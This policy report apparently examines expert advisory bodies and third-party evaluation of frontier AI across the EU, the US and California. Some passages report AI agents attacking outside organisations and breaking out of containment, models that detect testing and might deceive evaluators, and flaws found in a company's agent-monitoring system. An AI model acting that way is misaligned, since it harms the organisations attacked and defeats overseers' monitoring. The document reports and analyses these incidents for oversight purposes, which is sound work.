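Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts between August 2025 and August 2026, before it gained its full investigative powers. The panel did not exist for ten of those twelve months.

The Commission had not publicly reported any qualified alert by 25 November 2026. It may have received some, since alerts need not be public, but this seems unlikely because the panel was still working out the scope of its first projects when it met on 23 November. Those projects will cover evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

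By then the AI Office had acted on the most obvious case, the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents on outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on Euronews reporting.

The panel helped with this work informally. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models and AI that improves itself. It then contributed questions to the requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had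 changed in response.

This is a good use of outside experts, who can often tell which question a company would find hardest to avoid. It provides little evidence about the alert procedure, because the AI Office was willing to act and the attack on Hugging Face was already widely known. An alert would be most valuable for a danger that the office had missed or would prefer not to address.

An alert also cannot widen what the law covers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is testing them, and some lawyers argue that its research exemption excludes such tests. If they are right, the Commission might be unable to punish anyone even if all 60 experts agreed that a test was dangerous.

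In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three non-profits and their co-signatories observed that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. A panel of part-time experts can't check them on its own. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission has also hired outside specialists, including METR.

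### A regulator that chooses its own advisers

The Commission controls most of the panel's administration. It appoints the members and the chair, decides on renewals, and assigns the paid tasks. Its staff run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The secretariat can also withhold an opinion from publication to protect business secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union", a phrase broad enough to cover a trade dispute with the United States.

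There are sensible reasons for some of this. The AI Office needs people who can answer its technical questions, and it knows best what those questions are. Leaving appointments to companies or donors would be worse.

But the arrangement protects the panel from industry better than from the Commission. The Commission enforces the AI Act while also trying to build up a European AI industry and manage relations with Washington, so it may sometimes have political reasons to avoid a confrontation over a model. In such cases, members who want a second term would have a reason to hold back an alert that would embarrass the Commission, especially since terms last only two years.

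Several rules work against this pressure. Members may start an alert without permission, and they promise not to take instructions from anyone. The regulation lets the Commission dismiss them for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality, but not for giving an unwelcome opinion. Most members also have careers elsewhere and would lose little if the Commission dropped them. A single longer term would protect them further, as would letting the AI Board or national academies choose some of the members.

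### The advisory forum

The advisory forum's members openly represent interests. Article 67 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) requires the European Commission to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, small firms and other companies. The Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants. The EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies have permanent seats, as do three European standards bodies. The forum gives opinions when the AI Board or the Commission asks for them, and it has no equivalent of the scientific panel's qualified alert.

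Forum members are unpaid, according to ECTP, which circulated the call for applications. This favours companies, because a large firm can treat forum work as part of an employee's job, while a small charity has to take the time from its other work.

The forum started late. In April 2026, five individuals and 30 organisations, including Amnesty International and the consumer group BEUC, wrote to the head of the AI Office. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* gives the text. Applications had closed seven months earlier, and the signatories said that several requests for information about the timetable and the selection had not received a sufficient answer. Meanwhile, many discussions about applying the Act took place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board, which the signatories argued shut out groups without contacts in Brussels, particularly those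 working with the people most at risk from AI.

The Commission appointed the forum on 1 June, in the same announcement as the panel. The Commission does not seem to have answered the letter publicly. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which coordinated the letter, mentions no reply in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). In *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the Commission says it aimed for a balance of gender, geography and expertise in the selection, which gives rejected applicants little explanation.

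ECNL points out that, because of the delay, the forum missed the work on guidelines for high-risk AI systems and on the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. Companies with lobbyists in Brussels could presumably make their case on both without a forum.

ECNL also objects that only 36 of the 174 members, about a fifth, represent registered non-profits. This does not show that the Commission broke the rule on balance. Universities can also count as non-commercial, and some trade associations that speak for companies are registered as non-profits. ECNL has an interest in the question, since one of its staff has a seat.

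At the forum's second meeting, on 16 November, members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, who represents the non-commercial side, is deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which had signed the April letter. The other co-chair, Catarina Nunes Santos, comes from a Portuguese AI company. Sharing the post gives campaigners more influence than their number of seats would suggest. The AI Office still proposed the subjects it wanted advice on, and members discussed either AI companions or AI agents.

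A regulator can learn from such a forum whether a rule is workable and whom it would hurt. The regulator should be more careful about asking the forum whether a model is dangerous, because some members would gain or lose money from the answer. The EU made it easier to see where each piece of advice came from by putting companies in one body and independent scientists in another. The Oxford Martin initiative had suggested a similar separation to the UN.

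### The European Group on Ethics

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies has advised the Commission since the 1990s, on subjects that now include brain technology and dimming sunlight to cool the planet. It can respond to requests or choose its own subjects. Its secretariat coordinates the work and links the group to Commission policymakers.

On 16 November 2026 the group published a joint statement on AI with the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* warns that traditional safeguards are no longer enough. It supports letting low-risk uses move faster, but calls for stronger testing and human oversight of systems that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse. It also urges Europe to expand its ability to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it, and to learn from near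 misses as well as accidents.

The two groups also advised against compromising existing legislation, in a year when the EU was amending the AI Act. The ethicists and senior scientists can question the policy itself, while the scientific panel has less room to do so because its main job is to help the AI Office apply the Act as it stands.

The weakness of the older type of advisory body is that its advice does not trigger a procedure like the one for qualified alerts, which sets a two-week deadline for a decision. The Commission could promise to publish a reply to each statement within a few months. It could still reject the advice, but it would have to say why.

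## The United States: federal advisory boards, the Commerce Department's testing centre and California's working group

The European Union wrote rules for two particular bodies, whereas the United States has had a general law on federal advisory committees since 1972. Some committees can avoid the law's requirements, and it does not apply to a government unit that tests AI or to advisers chosen by a state governor. The American cases also show that elected officials may control what the experts say, a danger that a bar on company money cannot prevent.

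### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) after complaints that industry groups were advising agencies in private. The act applies to most groups that an agency or the president sets up for advice, if they include people from outside the federal government. Each committee needs a charter, which normally lapses after two years unless the government renews it. A federal official must attend every meeting and can adjourn it.

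The Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. A panel on aircraft engines can therefore have more engineers than a panel on passengers' rights. The Act also requires safeguards so that advice is not "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest", which covers pressure from the officials who choose the members as well as from industry.

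The balance rule is hard to enforce. The campaign group Public Citizen sued over a food safety committee that had members from the food industry but no consumer advocates. It lost on appeal in 1989, and the three judges disagreed about whether courts could apply the rule.

The rules on openness are more precise. An agency must announce meetings in advance, let the public attend and submit statements, keep minutes and make the committee's papers available. It can close a meeting for reasons such as national security or trade secrets. Subcommittees that report to the full committee can usually meet in private, so much of the drafting may be hidden from the public.

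A member's ethical duties depend on how the agency classifies them. A *special government employee* is appointed for their own expertise and must give the government their independent judgement. They must disclose their finances, and a criminal law bars them from matters in which they have a financial interest unless the agency grants a waiver. A *representative* speaks for an outside group, such as an industry or a trade union, and is exempt from these rules because they are expected to be partial. The FDA's drug committees have both kinds of member, but their industry representatives cannot vote, only join the discussion.

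The distinction works only if agencies apply it honestly. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned that some agencies had appointed experts as representatives even though they wanted the experts' own judgement. Those experts avoided a conflict-of-interest review, and the public could have mistaken them for independent scientists.

### The Homeland Security board

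The Department of Homeland Security announced its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024. The 2023 executive order on AI had required the department to create the board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. The order relied on a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary exempt an advisory committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), so the department, unlike most agencies, could choose how open the board would be.

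Thirteen of the 22 founding members were company chief executives:

| Group | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of technology companies | 10 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia |
| Chief executives of other companies | 3 | The heads of Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and Northrop Grumman |
| Civil society and think tanks | 5 | Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology |
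| Public officials | 3 | The governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle |
| Universities | 1 | Fei-Fei Li of Stanford |

Critics, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, compared the appointments to foxes guarding a henhouse. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary, replied that the members understood the board's mission was safety, not business development. He had deliberately left out social media companies, so neither Mark Zuckerberg nor Elon Musk had a seat.

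Mayorkas had a reasonable case for including some executives. Airlines and oil companies run infrastructure, and a developer's chief executive can commit the company to a change on the spot, which a professor cannot. But FACA requires balance across the whole board. The board had ten seats for technology companies but only one for an evaluator, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, and none for a trade union. Its only academic, Li, was also a founder of an AI company.

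The executives had conflicts of interest, however good their intentions. Huang, for example, owns a large stake in a company that sells most of the chips used to train AI. Recusal would have kept him out of much of the board's work, so he could sensibly serve only as an open representative of his industry. The EU's advisory forum treats its company members as industry representatives, whereas the American board's name suggested a panel of safety experts.

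In November 2024 the board published its main product, a framework of voluntary responsibilities for cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. It encouraged developers to support independent assessments of models that posed higher risks to infrastructure. The companies had accepted this in principle but were not obliged to do it, and the board did not last long enough to check whether they had.

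On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the department's acting secretary ended all memberships of its advisory committees, citing misuse of resources. Trump revoked the 2023 order the same day. The board had existed for less than nine months. Its many industry members did not protect it, and a more independent board would have been shut down in the same way.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

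Congress had already created an expert committee with a firmer legal basis, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which first met in May 2022. It advises the president and draws its members from industry, universities and civil society. Its first vice-chair, James Manyika, was a senior executive at Google.

The committee's advice about the US AI Safety Institute, the government's own testing unit, now looks prescient. In its *RECOMMENDATION* (2023), NAIAC urged the government to give the institute enough money for its own full-time researchers and computing power. The institute was assembling a consortium of companies, academics and campaigners, and the committee warned that volunteers should not lead sensitive work alone. It noted that the United Kingdom had committed an initial £100 million to its equivalent.

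If the companies wanted to do the testing themselves, this advice went against their wishes, which is some evidence that NAIAC's industry members did not control the committee. The committee expected the institute to benefit from belonging to "a neutral, independent federal agency", the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president.

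### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 without a law from Congress. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their models. Late that year, it and its British counterpart jointly published results for one model from each company.

The institute's early critics feared industry capture. In October 2024 AI companies asked Congress to give the institute a basis in law, and National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* called the request a case of companies choosing their own regulator. The article, by a former Trump administration official, also objected that the institute had taken $10 million from a fund meant for upgrading government technology. The institute had no power to regulate anyone, so the headline overstates the case. But the complaint about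 its legal basis was sound, and it became more important when the administration changed, because the new administration could redesign the institute without Congress, just as the previous one had created it.

In June 2025, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", CIO Dive reported, although the standards had been voluntary. His department did not immediately answer the outlet's questions about what had changed.

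In the autumn of 2026, CAISI was renamed for a second time, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing. The centre agrees voluntary tests with developers and focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with those of adversaries, opposes what it considers unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology and works toward US dominance of international standards.

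These duties conflict. A published finding that an American model is dangerous could help a foreign government justify the kind of rule the centre is supposed to resist. The centre therefore has a reason to withhold such findings, even if no company has ever paid it.

### A removed director and a pause on reports

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, then replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department thanked him and said it had decided to go in another direction. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. The administration had earlier declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models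 for "any lawful purpose".

Recent work for a company that the centre tests is a conflict of interest, and Brundage and colleagues would want a cooling-off period for a lead auditor with that background. But Burns's career was public before the department picked him, and recusal from Anthropic's models would have been an obvious remedy. A general rule would also have applied to people from every developer. Removing one person during a dispute with his former employer looks more like a political decision than an ethical one, though the department has not confirmed the reason.

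His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. In May the centre announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The new agreements gave the centre access to more companies just before it lost much of its freedom to tell the public what it found.

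On 2 June Trump signed an order that told the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman answered that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

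Security concerns partly justify the order to stop. It came as officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and a detailed report could show an attacker which model to use. But a tester can keep its methods secret and still publish a conclusion, as METR did at Anthropic.

The centre continued to publish some work. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when it was released. The assessment also found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. Later that month the centre and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.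 The centre has since issued guidance on incidents during training and testing, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

Both July assessments concerned foreign models. If the centre can describe the weaknesses of Chinese models but not those of American ones, its public record may make American models look safer by comparison than its evidence justifies. Regulators in other countries should treat that record as incomplete.

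### Complaints from both parties

Members of both parties objected. In a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked them to allow publication "to the extent possible" (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd supported a role for the security agencies, but argued that public findings were useful to American researchers and helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

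In August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to explain reports that the White House had forced out Burns and Fall, that the centre had removed documents about its agreements with companies, and that officials had blocked its assessments. Khanna also complained that the centre had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's own AI plan, the centre was supposed to study these subjects and publish its findings where appropriate. The summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment fits this complaint, since it covers capabilities and security but not censorship.

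Khanna counted Fall among the people the White House had ousted, but Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported in July that Fall had resigned, and the Commerce Department's statement gave no sign of a dispute. Arvind Raman became the centre's acting head while remaining NIST's director.

### Reporting informally to the White House

The centre's line of command was also changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before October. The administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions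 about AI.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons to please the technology industry, according to the story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Others thought being closer to Trump might bring the centre more influence and money.

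In its statement, the White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre or address who can change or hold back a test result. It said that Trump had established his Super Intelligence Force, had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks and would ensure American leadership.

An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal transfer. If the president moved the centre by written order, Congress could ask what the new managers were allowed to do, but a request by phone for a softer summary may leave no record. The framework for testing models before release is just as hard to examine, because the White House finished it in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that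 the administration later withheld key documents from a non-profit, despite an agreement the two had reached after a lawsuit.

There is no public evidence that anyone in the White House has rewritten one of the centre's findings. The pause on reports is a more serious problem than the new reporting line, because it has already limited what the public can learn.

### How political control differs from industry capture

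The centre depends on companies because it tests their models under voluntary agreements. But the companies did not order it to stop publishing, and at least one of them, OpenAI, called for more support for the centre a week before the Journal's story. That request may have been self-interested, since a respected federal tester could help a company argue against stricter state laws, but it still doesn't fit the idea that industry simply wanted the centre weakened.

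A tester captured by the industry would probably favour the industry as a whole, whereas a politically controlled one may favour some companies and punish others, depending on their relations with the president. Its bias can reverse after an election. It may also exaggerate the danger of foreign models or play down an incident that embarrasses the government. Anthropic could therefore have reason to fear the centre when a competitor did not, even if both gave it the same access.

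The two dangers can combine. An industry that has no influence over the testers can lobby the officials who supervise them, as the critics quoted by the Associated Press fear. Lobbying those officials would be cheaper for a company than winning over dozens of scientists, and much of it could happen in private.

Disclosure, recusal and divestment do little to prevent political control. Cairncross could still prefer to keep a bad result quiet even with no AI shares and no hope of a job in the industry. More useful protections would be a law establishing the centre, a director whom officials could not replace at will, and a duty to publish conclusions by a fixed date unless the centre gave a written security reason. Congress would have to provide most of these. A larger budget would help too, although the White House could exert control by withholding the money.

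Closeness to political leaders is not always harmful. The UK AI Security Institute is also part of a government, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the institute has more influence across government than CAISI, its American counterpart. It also observes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. This comparison may be unfair, because CAISI could have reported flaws that the companies did not mention. Its budget of $10 million a year is also about an eighth of the British institute's.

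### How California chose its experts

California's governor used advisers to settle a dispute about what the state should require of AI companies. On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm and could have made them liable if they failed to. He announced on the same day that three experts would help the state to develop a different approach:

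- Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, had been chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud. She had also co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up.
- Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, had spent more than two decades at Microsoft.
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

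Newsom chose them himself, without the open call that the UN and the EU used for their panels. Li was the most contentious choice. She had publicly opposed SB 1047 in early August, almost eight weeks before the veto, and her company, World Labs, was backed by Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against the bill. An outsider could reasonably suspect that Newsom, having just rejected strong rules, wanted experts who would support the veto.

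Chayes had left Microsoft in 2020, long enough ago to satisfy a rule like the 48-month one at PNAS. Cuéllar's closest tie to industry came later, in January 2026, when he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, on which RAND's Jason Matheny had once sat. Anthropic had endorsed the law that followed from the group's work. Nothing suggests that the prospect of the post influenced Cuéllar, but a cooling-off period would have prevented the question from arising.

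FACA does not bind state governments, so the group did not have to meet the act's standards for balance or open meetings. It published a draft on 18 March 2025 and invited written comments from anyone until 8 April. Three weeks is a short time for a small charity to respond to a technical document, but publishing a full draft was useful because critics could object to particular passages before the text was final. Readers could also compare the draft with the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which appeared on 17 June.

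The report was firmer than some people had expected from the appointments. It took no position on any bill, but it said that developers knew things about their models that the public needed to know, and it warned of the danger of waiting too long for evidence of harm. It cited tobacco and energy companies that had withheld evidence of danger. This counts against the suspicion that Newsom had picked the group to defend inaction. However, the group did not revive the duty of care at the centre of SB 1047, so its advice did not challenge the governor's main objection.

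### What entered SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January 2025. It originally contained whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing power. In July, after the report came out, he added requirements for companies to disclose their safety practices. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

| The working group's recommendation | SB 53 as signed |
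|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices and tests | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model |
| Report harmful incidents to the government | Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Protect whistleblowers | The law protects employees who work on serious safety risks, and large developers must provide an anonymous channel |
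| Encourage outside assessment and protect those who do it | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they need not use any, and researchers get no new legal protection |
| Avoid relying on computing power alone to decide who is covered | The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |

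The group clearly influenced the law. Its report came before Wiener's main additions, and the text of SB 53 refers to its work. But whistleblower protection was in the bill before the group had published a draft, so the group's influence does not explain all of the overlap. That influence also came partly from the governor's having appointed the group, since legislators who had seen him veto one bill could treat his experts' report as a guide to what he would sign.

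The match is weakest on outside assessment. Wiener's July version would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries could cover dangers that outside evaluators are not allowed to publish. But the companies write them, the public cannot see them, and California has no independent auditor to check whether they are right.

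## What companies and regulators do with outside findings

An outside evaluator's finding makes AI safer only if somebody acts on it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to follow the evaluators' advice, and the evaluators cannot force them to. Until late 2026, nobody had counted how often companies responded to evaluators' findings.

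### How often companies publicly responded

In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* through Harvard's Belfer Center. They gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

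The researchers then narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings that rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. Using those frameworks was sensible because a company cannot easily complain that its critics invented the standard. Of the 211 findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

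The researchers counted a company's action as a response only if it was specific, proportionate, publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding. It could be, for example, a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%.

Governments did little better. The researchers documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

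### Unannounced fixes and untested ones

The 86% may include findings that companies acted on. A company could have retrained a model without saying so, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator whose finding prompted it, and the researchers would have counted neither. Companies sometimes have a good reason for silence, since a detailed account of a repaired weakness can help criminals attack other models that still have it. Companies also had less than four months to respond to the latest findings, from August 2026, before the study appeared.

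The definition also seems to exclude reasoned refusals. A company that publicly explained why it thought a test was flawed would have offered no mitigation, so the finding would presumably stay among the 154. A regulator would still learn a good deal from the explanation.

The count could also be too high. A company may credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned, and the change may not work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not properly run tests "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". The public therefore had only OpenAI's assurance that the finished safeguards worked.

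Casper has co-written other papers in favour of deeper access for evaluators, so he had a view on the subject before he began counting. But the main uncertainty comes from the companies' silence, and more neutral researchers would have faced it too. The Belfer Center study does establish that a regulator can seldom confirm from the public record that a company has dealt with a problem.

A duty to reply would fix part of this problem. A company would have to say within a set time whether it had repaired the fault, disputed the finding or accepted the risk. Casper and his co-authors want formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those in industries such as food, drugs and transport.

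### Why access is not yet evidence

In 2026 several frontier AI companies promised to give evaluators much more access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful. Working inside a company gives evaluators an opportunity to gather evidence, but they still have to measure something, show that the measurement supports a particular claim, and let other people examine both steps.

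Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that safety evaluations are experiments and deserve the same scrutiny as other experiments. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests that policymakers ask what somebody is claiming about a system, what they tested, and why the test supports the claim. For example, a model might do well on questions about dangerous pathogens because it knows general microbiology, so the score alone would not show that it could help someone build a weapon.

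Developers accept that safety tests have limits. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built. The claim is only as sound as those tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Such tests reveal little about an agent that works alone on a computer for hours.

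Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model that could both do this and deceive people might appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently afterwards. Apollo proposes deeper access, including white-box access, which lets evaluators study a model's internal workings as well as its outputs. Evaluators sometimes can't measure a model well without access, though access alone may not be enough.

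The same is true of risks that arise inside a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the British research organisation GovAI, makes much the same case for embedding evaluators as Apollo did. The paper also reports that in March 2026 METR examined the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Evaluators had gained much more access since 2024, when *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* observed that METR seemed to have had no special access to unreleased models since the first half of 2023.

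Letting outsiders check the work is still the weakest step. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with reporting incidents in which their research models compromised other organisations' systems, but says nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

### Doubts about who produces the evidence

The researchers who criticised OpenAI's assessment programme to NPR worried mainly about its narrow scope and limited access. Other critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough for their results to count as outside evidence.

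*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's tests and risks. Companies carried out 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from the developers they helped assess. The study could include only what companies, evaluators and funders had disclosed.

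The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that safety claims rely entirely on tests that companies produce or assessors that companies select. This is slightly overstated, because government institutes also test models, though they usually need the company's agreement.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, whose author works with the campaign group ControlAI, makes the more radical objection that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. If outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous, its developer can carry on until they do, and may present their failure to find a problem as a sign of safety.

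This is a real danger, but it depends on how governments use evaluations. Apollo Research proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. That puts the burden back on the company to explain why its model is safe. The proposal would achieve little unless companies faced some consequence when their claims failed. Apollo itself warns that embedded evaluations may not accomplish much if companies largely disregard the findings when making decisions.

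### What the companies want from assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has published a report on how its members use third-party assessments. The Forum regards them as a complement to internal testing, not a replacement. It considers them particularly valuable when a model approaches or has reached a capability threshold in the company's safety framework. They can also help when a company introduces a new kind of safeguard, or when a test needs specialised or classified knowledge that the company lacks.

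The report distinguishes three functions, which are not equally useful to a regulator:

| Function | What the assessor does | What a regulator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Repeats the company's tests, or reviews its methods and reasoning | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims, though the assessor may inherit blind spots from the company's methods |
| Robustness | Applies its own methods, or tries to break the safeguards | Whether the claims survive a different test |
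| Supplementation | Adds expertise or staff to the company's internal testing | Very little, unless the company publishes the results |

The companies have practical reasons for limiting this work. Few organisations can do it well, and repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. Models do not always give the same answer to the same question, so even a careful repetition may produce a different result. The Frontier Model Forum also wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and only after proving they can protect it.

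The company decides when a model is close enough to a threshold to justify an outside assessment, so a developer that underestimates its model will see the least need for one when it would be most useful. These judgements can be very close, as METR found when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report.

The report lists independence of judgement as one mark of an effective assessment, but it sets no rules on fees, conflicts of interest or the right to publish. It allows a company's own employees to carry out some open-ended tests if they are sufficiently independent of the teams whose work they check. It describes practices that members of the industry body use or have considered, and it does not cover regulatory compliance. A regulator therefore cannot treat membership as a promise to follow any of these practices.

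### Outside evaluation under the EU Code of Practice

The European Union has moved closer to requiring outside evaluation. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, as well as run their own tests.

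Under the Code, qualified evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any confidential business information they receive. An evaluator could meet all these requirements while hoping for a job at the company, so the AI Office would have to examine the evaluator's independence separately.

A signatory can go without outside evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable earlier model. It can also do so if it tried early on to find qualified evaluators and failed, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

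Both exceptions are reasonable, since testing every minor update would waste scarce specialists' time and a company cannot hire qualified evaluators if there are none. But the first lets a company avoid an outside check based on its own comparison of two models. The second could reward a company for offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. Before allowing the second exception, the AI Office should ask to see the terms offered as well as the list of people who declined.

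The Code is also vague about what evaluators may see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that it calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, and that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. MINT Research reports that the auditing institute AVERI reads the Code similarly, as requiring signatories to ensure adequate access, information and time. Neither "appropriate" nor "adequate" settles whether the ten business days that METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1 would be enough. The AI Office could settle this by publishing minimum terms for each kind of test.

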